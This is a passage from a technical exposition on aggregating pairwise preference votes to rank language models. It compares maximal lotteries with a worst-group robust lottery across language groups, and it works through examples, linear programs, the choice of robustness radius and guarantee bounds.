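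Further down, three models shared a level because they formed a cycle. GPT4All-13B-Snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by two votes, RWKV beat ChatGLM-6B by twenty, and ChatGLM beat GPT4All by two. Each model's weight is again proportional to the margin between the other two, so GPT4All gets 20/24, or 83%, and the others get 2/24 each. Lanctot and colleagues present such cycles as structure that other methods miss. But this cycle would have disappeared if two of the people who preferred ChatGLM to GPT4All had voted the other way, because GPT4All would then have beaten every remaining model and been alone on the level.

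These margins are differences in vote counts, while Khalaf and colleagues use differences in vote shares. With vote counts, the lottery depends more on pairs that visitors compared often. The game still has a value of 0, but the lottery may not guarantee a 50% win rate.

Exact ties make the scores even less reliable. Lanctot and colleagues also ranked eight programs that play Atari games, treating each of 54 games as one voter. Two programs, A3C and Dueling DDQN, tied with each other and beat the other six, so every split of the weight between them was a maximal lottery. A3C scored 3.98 and Dueling DDQN scored 3.02. When the researchers added a human player and a random one, the two programs were still tied, but their order reversed, with A3C at 5.17 and Dueling DDQN at 5.83. The differences in score came from the computation, not from results in the games.

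### How the pooled lottery depends on group weights

In the running example, let $\alpha$ be the weight of the English votes and $1-\alpha$ the weight of the Spanish ones. The pooled matrix is

$$M(\alpha) = \alpha M^{\text{EN}} + (1-\alpha) M^{\text{ES}}.$$

Both groups prefer A to B and B to C by 0.6, so those two margins do not depend on $\alpha$. A's margin over C is $0.6\alpha - 0.6(1-\alpha) = 0.6(2\alpha - 1)$, which changes sign at one half. Above one half, A beats both rivals and gets all the weight. Below one half, the pooled votes form a cycle in which C beats A by $0.6(1-2\alpha)$. Making each weight proportional to the margin between the other two models gives

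$$p^\star(\alpha) = \begin{cases} (1,\, 0,\, 0) & \text{if } \alpha > \tfrac12, \\[4pt] \dfrac{(1,\; 1-2\alpha,\; 1)}{3-2\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha < \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

| English weight α | A's pooled win rate against C | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 44% | 45.5% | 9.1% | 45.5% |
| 0.49 | 49.4% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
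| 0.51 | 50.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As $\alpha$ falls below one half, the lottery jumps from $(1, 0, 0)$ to almost exactly $(1/2, 0, 1/2)$. When $\alpha$ is exactly one half, A and C tie, and every mix of the two with at least half the weight on A is maximal. Khalaf and colleagues use this example to argue that maximal lotteries are too sensitive to the makeup of the voter population.

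The jump has little effect on the guarantee for pooled votes but a much larger effect on the guarantee for each group. At $\alpha = 0.51$, an even mix of A and C guarantees 49.7% on pooled votes, compared with 50% for A alone. Switching from the even mix to A alone lowers the guarantee among Spanish votes from 35% to 20% and raises it among English votes from 35% to 50%.

The weights are also a poor measure of quality. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 0.5, C gets more weight than B because C beats A on the pooled votes and B does not, even though B beats C by 80 to 20 in both groups. The repeated procedure of Lanctot and colleagues would rank the models A, B, C at $\alpha = 0.51$. At 0.49, it would put all three on one level, with A and C tied ahead of B within that level.

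At $\alpha = 0.7$, which is close to the share of English in the Arena votes, A beats both rivals on the pooled votes. The lottery therefore consists of A alone, although A wins only 20% of the Spanish votes against C.

A maximal lottery mixes models when the pooled majorities form a cycle, but a minority's disagreement alone does not give its preferred model any weight. Here the lottery puts all the weight on A. Random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and follows that voter's first choice, would split the weight between A and C 62 to 38 if they were the only models.

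Population-consistency does not help the Spanish-speaking voters either, because it applies only when the rule would choose the same lottery for both groups. Here it selects A alone from the English votes and an equal mix of all three models from the Spanish votes. A mix of two-thirds A and one-third B would guarantee a 40% win rate in each group, but the rule excludes it because A beats that mix by 60 to 40 in the pooled votes.

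## The worst-group objective and what it guarantees

A maximal lottery depends only on pooled votes, so it misses the mix of two-thirds A and one-third B, which guarantees 40% in both groups. A rule that protects groups has to score each lottery group by group. The pure worst-group rule takes a lottery's lowest win rate against any opponent in any group and chooses the lottery for which that number is highest. With $K$ groups and margin matrices $M^{(1)}, \dots, M^{(K)}$, it solves

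$$\max_{p}\; \min_{k}\; \min_{a}\; p^\top M^{(k)} e_a .$$

Here $e_a$ is the lottery that always plays model $a$, so $p^\top M^{(k)} e_a$ is the margin of $p$ against $a$ in group $k$. If the solution has value $v$, the worst-group guarantee is $1/2 + v/2$. Group sizes do not enter the formula, so a language with 100 votes counts as much as one with 10,000.

### The three-model example

For a lottery with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, the margins are:

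| Opponent | English votes | Spanish votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | $-0.6\,(p_B + p_C)$ | $0.6\,(p_C - p_B)$ |
| B | $0.6\,(p_A - p_C)$ | $0.6\,(p_A - p_C)$ |
| C | $0.6\,(p_A + p_B)$ | $0.6\,(p_B - p_A)$ |

Two of these six margins pull in opposite directions. Among English votes, A beats both rivals, so any weight on B or C lowers the margin against A. Among Spanish votes, C beats A, so weight on A lowers the margin against C. If $v$ is the lowest of the six margins, then

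$$v \le -0.6\,(1 - p_A), \qquad v \le 0.6\,(p_B - p_A) \le 0.6\,(1 - 2p_A).$$

Doubling the left bound and adding the right one cancels $p_A$ and leaves $3v \le -0.6$, so $v$ is at most −0.2 and no lottery guarantees a win rate above 40%. Only $p = (2/3,\, 1/3,\, 0)$ meets both bounds exactly, and its other margins are all at least −0.2.

| Lottery | Guaranteed in English | Guaranteed in Spanish | Worst-group guarantee |
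|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| B alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One third each | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Half A, half C | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Two-thirds A, one-third B | 40% | 40% | 40% |

B gets some weight, even though A beats it by 80 to 20 in both groups, because it helps against C. A's only weakness is its loss to C among Spanish votes, where A wins 20% against C, B wins 80%, and C ties with itself at 50%. Moving weight from A to B therefore raises the Spanish win rate against C twice as much as moving the same weight to C would. Among English votes, both moves lower the win rate by the same amount, because A beats B and C equally.

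A beats the chosen mix by 60 to 40 in both groups, so majorities of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking voters would choose A alone over the mix. The worst-group rule still selects the mix because its guarantee must also hold against C, which would beat A in four out of five comparisons among Spanish-speaking voters. This makes sense if Spanish-speaking users could switch to a service that runs C. If A is the only realistic alternative, the mix serves neither group better than A would.

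### Why changing the group weights is not enough

The simpler remedy of keeping the maximal lottery and giving the Spanish votes more weight cannot produce the worst-group lottery in this example. Whatever the weight, the maximal lottery gives C at least as much probability as B.

With fixed weights, a lottery faces only one opponent and can copy it, so a 50% win rate is always possible. Under the worst-group rule, each group can have a different opponent, here A among English votes and C among Spanish ones. A single lottery can't copy both, so the guarantee falls below 50%.

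Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, prove a more general result of this kind. They compare options on several criteria, such as the speed and comfort of a self-driving car, with a separate matrix of win rates for each. An analyst chooses a target set of acceptable win rates. The "Blackwell winner" is the lottery whose win rates stay closest to the target set against its worst opponent. If the target is at least 50% on every criterion and distance means the largest shortfall, this is the worst-group rule with criteria in place of groups. They show that for some targets and preferences, no weighting of the criteria singles out the Blackwell winner.

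They also tested mixes of five driving policies. Of 41 participants, 66% preferred one Blackwell winner to the policy that had won the overall comparisons, but 71% preferred the overall winner to another Blackwell winner. The study provides little evidence about mixes of language models, because its targets were not 50% on every criterion and the simulated car switched policies during a drive, so participants judged a blend. A lottery over language models draws one model for each comparison, so it cannot beat an opponent that beats all of its models.

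### Upper and lower limits

The worst-group guarantee cannot exceed 50%, since no lottery guarantees more than that even in one group. It reaches 50% exactly when some lottery is maximal in every group. One model that loses to no other in any group is enough, since always choosing it guarantees 50% everywhere. The guarantee also reaches 50% if two groups have the same three-model cycle, one with margins of 0.2 and the other with margins of 0.6, because an equal mix of the three models guarantees 50% in both.

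There is also a level below which the guarantee cannot fall. Take the maximal lottery of each of the $K$ groups and average them. In any group, a draw comes from that group's own maximal lottery with probability $1/K$ and then wins at least half the time. Even if every other draw loses, the win rate is at least

$$\frac{1}{K} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2K}.$$

This guarantee is 25% for two groups and 12.5% for four. The average is needed only for the proof, and the best lottery often guarantees more. In the running example, the average is $(2/3,\, 1/6,\, 1/6)$, which guarantees 35%.

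No guarantee above $1/(2K)$ holds for all votes. Suppose there are $K$ groups and $K$ models, and each group unanimously has a different favourite. In group $k$, a lottery can at best tie with the favourite, by drawing that same model. If it does so with probability $p_k$, its win rate against the favourite is $p_k/2$. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is $1/K$ or less, and the worst-served group gets a win rate of at most $1/(2K)$.

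A guarantee of 25% is better than it sounds in this extreme case. With two groups, an even mix gives each group its unanimous favourite half the time. The win rate is 25% rather than 50% only because the favourite ties with itself, and a tie counts as half a win. Either model alone would guarantee 0%.

When there are fewer models than groups, the guarantee depends on the number of models. An equal mix of $m$ models picks the opponent itself with probability $1/m$, which counts as half a win, so the mix wins at least $1/(2m)$ of the time in every group, however many groups there are.

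Real groups are rarely unanimous, and milder preferences raise the limit. If no margin in any group is larger than $c$, averaging the groups' maximal lotteries guarantees at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{c}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With four groups and no contest more lopsided than 60 to 40, $c$ is 0.2 and the guarantee is at least 42.5%. If contests can be as lopsided as 80 to 20, the guarantee is at least 27.5%.

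### Worst win rate and worst regret

A group's regret is the highest win rate that a lottery chosen for it alone could guarantee, minus the win rate that the lottery in use guarantees. Every group's own maximal lottery guarantees exactly 50%, so if lottery $p$ guarantees a win rate of $g_k(p)$ in group $k$, that group's regret is $1/2 - g_k(p)$. Because the 50% term is the same for all groups, the lottery that maximizes the lowest guarantee also minimizes the largest regret. In the running example, A alone leaves regrets of 0 points in English and 30 in Spanish, and the worst-group lottery leaves 10 in each.

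Most machine learning problems have no such common ceiling. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which the two goals conflict. One source of data always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose one estimate for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

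| Estimate | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the largest loss selects 0.6. This lowers the loss by 0.03 on the random source, where any estimate does badly, but raises it by 0.21 on the constant source. Minimizing the largest regret selects 0.3.

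Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out the same problem in a method that trains a language model to minimize the largest training loss of any group. A group's loss can be below the maximum but still far above the lowest loss possible for that group. The worst-group rule avoids this problem, but only because it measures results by guaranteed win rates.

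Regret also has a weakness, which the worst-group rule shares. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, one option has a loss of 0.5 on the first source and 0.9 on the second, while another has a loss of slightly more than 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Minimizing the largest regret selects the option with the loss of 0.9, for a tiny gain on the first source. The worst-group rule could similarly accept a large loss in well-served groups for a tiny gain in the worst-served one.

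The common ceiling also does not measure how good the models are. If every model writes poor Polish, some lottery still guarantees 50% among Polish votes. The rule equalizes how well groups do relative to the available models, but one group may still get much better answers than another.

To connect win rates with satisfaction, we need an assumption about how people vote. Brodkey and colleagues assume that each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that the person chooses between two answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the better answer wins. If $W$ is a group's average satisfaction under some lottery, $W^\star$ is the most that any one lottery could give the group, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest margin by which an opponent beats the lottery there, their argument gives

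$$W \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{e^{\beta}+1}\; W^\star \;-\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 4$, a person who finds one answer perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect one 98% of the time. A win-rate guarantee of 50% then means the group's average satisfaction is at least 48% of the best possible, $W^\star$. A guarantee of 40% corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which lowers the bound by 0.1. With that guarantee and $W^\star = 0.8$, the group's average satisfaction is at least 0.29.

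The bound is low because people in a group can have opposite preferences of unequal strength, and votes barely reflect the difference in strength. If everyone in the group has the same favourite answer, a sharper bound from the same paper gives at least 0.59. A win-rate guarantee is therefore more informative about satisfaction in groups whose members agree.

### Which groups set the result

Groups whose members agree also have more influence on the chosen lottery. Suppose one group prefers model X to model Y by a margin of $c$, and another prefers Y to X by a margin of $d$. If X has weight $x$, the lowest margins in the two groups are $-c(1-x)$ and $-dx$. The best lottery makes them equal:

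$$x = \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

Each group's favourite gets weight in proportion to that group's margin. If the group that favours X is split 55 to 45 and the group that favours Y is split 95 to 5, X gets 10% of the weight and Y gets 90%. These weights would be the same even if the group that favours X had a hundred times as many voters.

With more groups, a closely divided group may have no effect on the worst-group objective. If no model beats another by more than 55 to 45 within a group, every lottery over models wins at least 45% there, so that group cannot be the worst served when another gets only 40%. In the example from Agarwal and Zhang, the random source determined which estimate had the smaller worst loss. Here, random voting instead makes a group less likely to determine the result, because it pulls win rates toward 50%, the highest win rate a group can be guaranteed.

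Ties shrink margins in the same way if each counts as half a win. Khalaf and colleagues exclude ties, so this does not affect their calculations.

A margin can also be near zero because two sets of people have strong, opposite preferences. The rule could protect them only if the data had a label that separated them.

### Winners, dominated models and weaker copies

Khalaf and colleagues define the rule for any set $\mathcal{M}$ of margin matrices that is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. The score of a lottery is its lowest margin over the whole set,

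$$V(p, \mathcal{M}) = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \min_{q} \; p^\top M q,$$

and a robust lottery is any $p$ with the highest score. If the set contains only the pooled matrix, this is the maximal lottery. If it contains every weighted average of the groups' matrices, it is the pure worst-group rule, because a weighted average of margins is never lower than the lowest of them. A radius between 0 and 1 gives sets in between. The matrices could also stand for different tasks, or for the range of margins that a limited number of votes leaves open.

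A robust lottery always exists, and any mix of two robust lotteries is also robust. Adding matrices to the set cannot raise the best score, so including a fifth language can only lower the guarantee or leave it unchanged.

Three theorems describe which models get weight. The simplest applies when there is a robust Condorcet winner, meaning a model that loses to no other under any matrix in the set. Putting all the weight on that model is a robust lottery because it reaches the 50% ceiling. If the model also beats each rival under at least one matrix, this is the only robust lottery, because any other lottery puts weight on some rival and loses to the winner under a matrix where the winner beats that rival.

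A model that beats every rival in every group thus keeps all the weight, and protecting the worst-served group doesn't lower the average win rate. Khalaf and colleagues grouped Arena votes by four prompt languages and found a worst-group lottery of 36.3% Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7% DeepSeek R1, 27.4% Llama 4 Maverick Exp and 6.7% Claude Opus 4. Because the weight is split, the theorem implies that no model in their data beats every rival in all four languages. The maximal lottery, by contrast, puts all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

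By the theorem on dominated models, a robust lottery gives model $y$ no weight if some model $x$ has a higher margin than $y$ against every opponent under every matrix, because moving that weight to $x$ would raise every margin. Beating a model in every group is not enough to dominate it. In the running example, A beats B in both groups, but B does better than A against C among Spanish votes, so B can keep its one-third weight.

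The theorem on weaker copies covers the case where a developer enters many versions of one model. A weaker copy does no better than the original against any opponent under any matrix. If such copies join the list, moving their weight to the original in any robust lottery gives a robust lottery for the list without them. Entering ten inferior versions of C would therefore leave the solution at two-thirds A and one-third B. The theorem is stronger than the usual requirement for copies, which covers only exact duplicates, and it rules out the trick with the red and green options that works on a Bradley–Terry ranking.

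The condition must hold in every group. A version of C that is slightly worse overall but better in Spanish does not count as a weaker copy, and it can gain weight. Like the guarantees for maximal lotteries, the theorem assumes exact margins.

### Three requirements and what they assume

Khalaf and colleagues prove that only one way of scoring lotteries meets three requirements. First, for a single margin matrix, the score must be the lottery's lowest margin, as in a maximal lottery. Second, if an analyst is unsure which of two sets of matrices is right, the score for both together must be the lower of the two separate scores. Third, small changes to a set of matrices must change the score only slightly.

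The proof starts with sets built from finitely many matrices. Each is a combination of sets with one matrix each, so repeatedly applying the requirement about two sets shows that its score is the lowest of the single-matrix scores. Sets of this kind can approximate any other set as closely as needed, so by continuity the result holds for every set.

The theorem shows that only one score is possible for someone who accepts worst-case reasoning and measures performance under a single matrix by the lowest margin. It offers little help in deciding whether to adopt a worst-case rule, because the requirement about two sets already assumes one. Someone who thinks a large gain for one group can make up for a small loss in another would average the two scores and reject that requirement.

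The corresponding theorem for maximal lotteries gives a stronger reason to adopt the rule. Brandl and Brandt note that population-consistency is defined without reference to lotteries, and neither of their two main requirements is stated in terms of margins or worst cases. Someone who doesn't already favor maximal lotteries could therefore accept both requirements.

### When two populations merge

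Robust lotteries do not satisfy population-consistency. A lottery is maximal if it has no negative margin against any opponent. If this holds in each of two populations, it also holds in a weighted average of them, so the lottery is still maximal after they merge. A robust lottery usually has some negative margins, and is best only because every other lottery has a lower minimum. Merging the populations can raise another lottery's minimum by more, enough that the robust lottery is no longer best.

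Suppose two countries of equal size each have older and younger voters, who compare models X and Y:

| | Older voters, X against Y | Younger voters, X against Y | Weight of X in the best lottery | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 90–10 | 30–70 | 2/3 | 36.7% |
| Country 2 | 40–60 | 70–30 | 2/3 | 43.3% |
| Both together | 65–35 | 50–50 | 1 | 50% |

Each country needs the same mix because its age groups disagree. In the merged data, younger voters are split evenly between X and Y, and older voters favour X overall. X alone then guarantees 50% in both age groups, while that mix guarantees only 45%. Part of the improvement comes only from how the voters are grouped, since younger voters in Country 1 still prefer Y by 70 to 30.

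In this example, merging groups with the same label makes the disagreement disappear. Khalaf and colleagues prove that population-consistency can fail even without this cancellation. They combine every matrix possible in one population with every matrix possible in the other. Their example has three models, X, Y and Z, and two groups in each population. Both populations include a group that ranks Z above Y above X. The second group in one population ranks Y above Z above X, while the second group in the other prefers X to Z and is otherwise indifferent.

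An even mix of Y and Z is a robust lottery in each population and guarantees 25%. When the populations are merged equally, the shared group can still make up all of the merged votes, because both populations contain it. The two groups that count against Z belong to different populations, so each can make up at most half of the merged votes. The lottery can therefore safely put more weight on Z, and a mix of one-third Y and two-thirds Z guarantees 33.3%.

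They also prove that merging two populations disrupts the guarantee less than it disrupts the choice of lottery. If one lottery is best for both populations, the best guarantee after merging is at least the weighted average of the two separate guarantees. If one model loses to no other in either population and beats each rival under at least one matrix in both, it remains the best choice after merging.

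Khalaf and colleagues argue that population-consistency is the wrong requirement for a worst-case rule, because merging can change which matrix is the worst one. This is reasonable for a rule meant to set a minimum, but giving up population-consistency has a practical drawback. If two countries agree on a maximal lottery, they can combine their votes and keep it, whereas if they agree on a worst-group lottery, they have to compute it again, and the answer may depend on whether older voters in both countries count as one group or two.

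## Computing the robust lottery and setting the degree of robustness

The result can depend on how voters are grouped, so an analyst must first choose the groups. Khalaf and colleagues group Arena votes by prompt language and HUMAINE votes by ethnic group or political affiliation. For Search Arena, a set of about 24,000 votes on models that search the web, they group votes by the language or purpose of the prompt. Groups can also be tests instead of people. In a collection of standard tests with right and wrong answers, each test is a group, and one model beats another on a question if only the first answers correctly.

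### From votes to one matrix per group

The next step is to count wins for each pair of models within each group. Pairs with very few votes give unreliable margins, so the Arena analysis covers only 23 of the 53 models in the public release. This restriction and the limit to four languages together exclude about 99,000 of roughly 136,000 votes. The guarantee then covers only opponents among the remaining models.

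Even on the shorter list, some counts are tiny. Five votes that all go to one model give a margin of 1, as if that model could never lose. Khalaf and colleagues therefore add a smoothing constant of 1. In its usual form, this gives each model one extra win in every pair:

$$M^{(k)}_{ij} = \frac{w^{(k)}_{ij} - w^{(k)}_{ji}}{n^{(k)}_{ij} + 2}.$$

Here $w^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the number of votes in group $k$ for model $i$ over model $j$, and $n^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the number of votes on the pair. A 5–0 result now gives a margin of 5/7, or a win rate of 86%. Smoothing has more effect in small groups. At the average number of votes per pair, it shrinks Chinese margins by about 17% and English ones by about 2%. Small groups therefore look slightly more evenly divided, and so slightly better served, than they would without smoothing.

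The result is four matrices with 253 separate margins each. The analyst then chooses reference weights $w_0$, which determine how much each group counts before any weight moves. The obvious default is each group's share of the votes, but a company could instead use the language mix of its own customers.

Averaging the four matrices with these weights may not match the matrix of raw pooled votes, because groups may compare different pairs. English accounts for 71% of all votes but only 54 of the 86 votes (63%) between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. If English-speaking voters preferred Opus by 60 to 40 and everyone else preferred Gemini by 70 to 30, Gemini would win the raw pooled votes with 51.2%, while Opus would win by the same amount in the weighted average of the matrices. The weighted average is easier to defend because it applies the same mix of voters to every pair. But it means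 the robust lottery with a radius of 0 can differ from a maximal lottery on the raw votes.

### The linear program for the pure worst-group rule

With a radius of 1, the reference weights have no effect. The worst-group objective becomes a linear program once the lowest margin has a variable of its own, $t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize} \quad & t \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_i p_i\, M^{(k)}_{ij} \ge t \quad \text{for every opponent } j \text{ and every group } k, \\
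& \sum_i p_i = 1, \qquad p_i \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The sum in the second line is the lottery's margin against opponent $j$ in group $k$. 23 models and 4 languages give 23 × 4 = 92 such inequalities and 24 unknowns (the 23 probabilities and $t$). The three-model example has six inequalities, one for each margin in its earlier table.

The optimization problem is linear in the unknowns, so standard software finds the exact optimum. As with the maximal lottery, it is enough to check single models as opponents.

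### The radius as a share of group weight

Between the maximal lottery and the pure worst-group rule, the radius $\rho$ limits how far the group weights may move from the reference weights. The allowed weights $w$ are those with

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_k |w_k - w_{0,k}| \le \rho .$$

The sum is halved because every move changes two weights. Moving 10 points from English to Polish changes the sum by 20 points but shifts only a tenth of the total weight, so $\rho = 0.1$ permits it. This measure is the total variation distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods that plan for the worst of many possible distributions, connects it with an older statistical model in which an arbitrary source supplies a fixed fraction of the data. If votes from any other mix of the four languages replaced a tenth of the Arena votes, the new weights would lie within $\rho = 0.1$.

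Suppose a lottery has margins $c_1, \dots, c_K$ against some opponent in the $K$ groups. The worst allowed weights take as much as possible from the group where the lottery does best and give it to the group where it does worst. For small $\rho$, the lottery's score against that opponent is therefore

$$\text{average margin} - \rho \times (\text{highest group margin} - \text{lowest group margin}),$$

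where the average uses the reference weights. A lottery's overall score is the lowest of these numbers over all opponents. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the same expression for losses in general, with a radius defined as twice $\rho$.

The formula holds for every lottery and opponent as long as $\rho$ is no larger than the smallest group's weight, and no larger than the total weight outside the largest group. On the Arena data, the limit is the Chinese share of 0.069. Beyond it, the best-served group may run out of weight, and the next-best-served group then has to give up some of its own. The score for any radius is

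$$\rho \times (\text{lowest group margin}) + (1-\rho) \times (\text{average margin over the worst-served } 1-\rho \text{ of the weight}),$$

which is the form that *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) uses for costs in control problems. Once $\rho$ is large enough to move all the weight into any one group, a further increase has no effect. For Arena, this happens at 1 − 0.069 = 0.931.

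### The general linear program

For a radius between 0 and 1, the program has to find the best lottery while allowing for the worst weights. Khalaf and colleagues use linear programming duality, which replaces the search for the lowest value over all allowed weights with a search for the highest value over some auxiliary variables. The computer can then choose those variables and the lottery together:

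$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize} \quad & t \\
\text{subject to} \quad & t \le \mu_a - 2\rho\lambda_a + \sum_k w_{0,k}\,\gamma_{a,k} && \text{for every opponent } a, \\
& \mu_a + \gamma_{a,k} \le p^\top M^{(k)} e_a && \text{for every } a \text{ and } k, \\
& -\lambda_a \le \gamma_{a,k} \le \lambda_a, \quad \lambda_a \ge 0 && \text{for every } a \text{ and } k, \\
& \textstyle\sum_i p_i = 1, \quad p_i \ge 0 .
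\end{aligned}$$

As before, $p$ is the lottery and $t$ is its score. The other variables belong to one opponent $a$ at a time:

- $\mu_a$ is a common level from which the program measures the lottery's margins in all the groups.
- $\gamma_{a,k}$ is the amount above or below that level at which group $k$ counts. The second inequality allows a group to count at its actual margin or lower, but never higher.
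- $\lambda_a$ is the largest deviation from the common level that any group may have. The term $2\rho\lambda_a$ is a penalty for differences between groups.

With $\rho = 0$ there is no penalty, so every group counts at its actual margin and the score is the ordinary average. For small $\rho$, the program sets $\mu_a$ halfway between the highest and lowest margins and $\lambda_a$ to half the gap between them, so the score is the average minus $\rho$ times the gap. For larger $\rho$ below 1, it counts the best-served groups at less than their actual margins. With $\rho = 1$ the penalty is so high that the best choice is $\lambda_a = 0$, so every group counts at the lowest margin.

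For the Arena data, this program has 162 variables and 299 inequalities, not counting the nonnegativity constraints on $p_i$ and $\lambda_a$. This is still very small for a linear program.

The problem here is easy because only the group weights vary. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study a language model that chooses among answers to a prompt, and they let the win rates themselves vary. Their radius limits the total change over all pairs, measured by a statistical divergence. A radius of about 0.02 can turn one 60–40 contest into an even one, or make smaller changes to several. They also penalize the opponent for moving away from a reference model, so the hardest opponent is a blend of answers and can't be found by checking answers one at a time. Their problem belongs to a class that is NP-hard in general, meaning that no fast method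 is known for all cases. They solve an easier substitute whose value, up to a small error, is never higher than the original's.

### How the example changes as the radius grows

In the three-model example, let the reference weights be 70% English and 30% Spanish. A's margin against C is 0.6 among English votes and −0.6 among Spanish votes, which gives an average of 0.24 and a gap of 1.2. Its score against C is therefore $0.24 - 1.2\rho$, which stays positive until $\rho = 0.2$, when the English weight can fall to one half. Up to that point, A beats both rivals under all the allowed weights, so the robust lottery puts all its probability on A.

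For larger $\rho$, the best lottery gives A some probability $x$ and B the rest. Its margin against A is $-0.6(1-x)$ in both groups, whatever the weights. Against C, its margin is 0.6 in English and $0.6(1-2x)$ in Spanish, so the average is $0.6 - 0.36x$ and the gap is $1.2x$. The best $x$ makes the two scores equal:

$$-0.6(1-x) = 0.6 - 0.36x - 1.2\rho x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{0.8+\rho}.$$

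The formula applies up to $\rho = 0.7$, where all the English weight can move to Spanish. For $\rho \ge 0.7$, the solution is the pure worst-group lottery.

| Radius ρ | Allowed English weight | Weight of A | Weight of B | Guaranteed in English | Guaranteed in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 50–90% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 40–100% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 47.3% | 25.5% |
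| 0.45 | 25–100% | 80% | 20% | 44% | 32% |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0–100% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 40% | 40% |

An intermediate radius gives a guarantee for mixtures of groups, which can be much higher than the guarantee for a single group. At $\rho = 0.3$, the lottery is guaranteed to win at least 47.3% of comparisons in any mix of votes that is at least 40% English, but only 25.5% among Spanish-speaking voters alone.

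The effect of a given radius also depends on the data. If English had 90% of the reference weight, A would keep all the probability until $\rho = 0.4$. A small minority thus needs a larger radius than a big one before the rule moves any probability away from the majority's preferred model, even if the two minorities disagree with the majority equally strongly. Only a radius near 1 removes this dependence on group size.

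### What a limited number of votes can justify

One reason to choose a radius above 0 is that the group weights are estimates. Suppose the votes are a random sample from a population whose true group weights are $w^\star$. With the true weights, a maximal lottery would have a lowest margin of 0. Khalaf and colleagues define regret as the amount by which the chosen lottery falls short of this. For $n$ votes and $K$ groups, they set

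$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

or 1 if this is larger. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights lie within $\rho$ of the estimated ones and the regret of the robust lottery is at most $4\rho$.

For the Arena data, $n$ is 37,109 and $K$ is 4. At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and

$$\rho \approx 0.010 + 0.014 = 0.024 .$$

The regret is then at most 0.098, so the lottery guarantees a win rate of at least 45.1% under the true weights. Even this small radius is larger than needed, because the 95% margin of error for the English share is about half a percentage point.

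The theorem does not show that the robust lottery handles this error better than a maximal lottery. Two lemmas from the same proof bound the maximal lottery's regret by $2\rho$, half the theorem's bound for the robust lottery. This is because the maximal lottery has no negative margin under the estimated weights, and moving a share $\rho$ of the weight can lower any margin by at most $2\rho$. These upper bounds don't settle which lottery does better in practice, but they give no reason to prefer the robust one. Both bounds also treat the group matrices as exact, although with only a few votes per pair the matrices are much less certain than the weights.

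Uncertainty about the weights therefore cannot justify a large radius on Arena. With four groups, the formula gives $\rho = 0.2$ for a dataset of about 560 votes and $\rho = 0.5$ for about 90. Anyone who uses such a radius with tens of thousands of votes is making a choice about fairness or preparing for a change in who uses the models. Ahmed and colleagues likewise write that experts or users generally choose the radius in their method, though they also suggest deriving it from the number of comparisons.

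The choice of radius $\rho$ depends on which of the two purposes it serves. A company that expects English to fall from 71% of its traffic to no less than 50% could choose $\rho = 0.21$, and past changes in its language mix would help it decide. To protect every language equally regardless of size, the company should set $\rho = 1$, which requires no forecast.

### Why few models receive weight

The worst-group lottery on the Arena votes gives weight to only four of the 23 models. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a theorem supports this pattern. It states that some lottery scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best one while using no more than

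$$\max\left\{\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(4m),\; \frac{32\rho^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(8mK)\right\}$$

of the $m$ models. The proof draws models at random from the best lottery, with repeats, and gives each draw equal weight. With enough draws, all the margins are close to the original ones.

For 23 models and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is 5 points of win rate, the first term allows 3,617 models. It still allows 36 at $\varepsilon = 1$, the largest value the theorem covers, which corresponds to a loss of 50 points. The theorem therefore places no effective limit on the number of models used from a list of 23. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would restrict that number only for lists of more than about 8,300. It also applies only to radii where the small-$\rho$ formula is valid, up to 0.069 on the Arena data, while the four-model lottery has a radius of 1.

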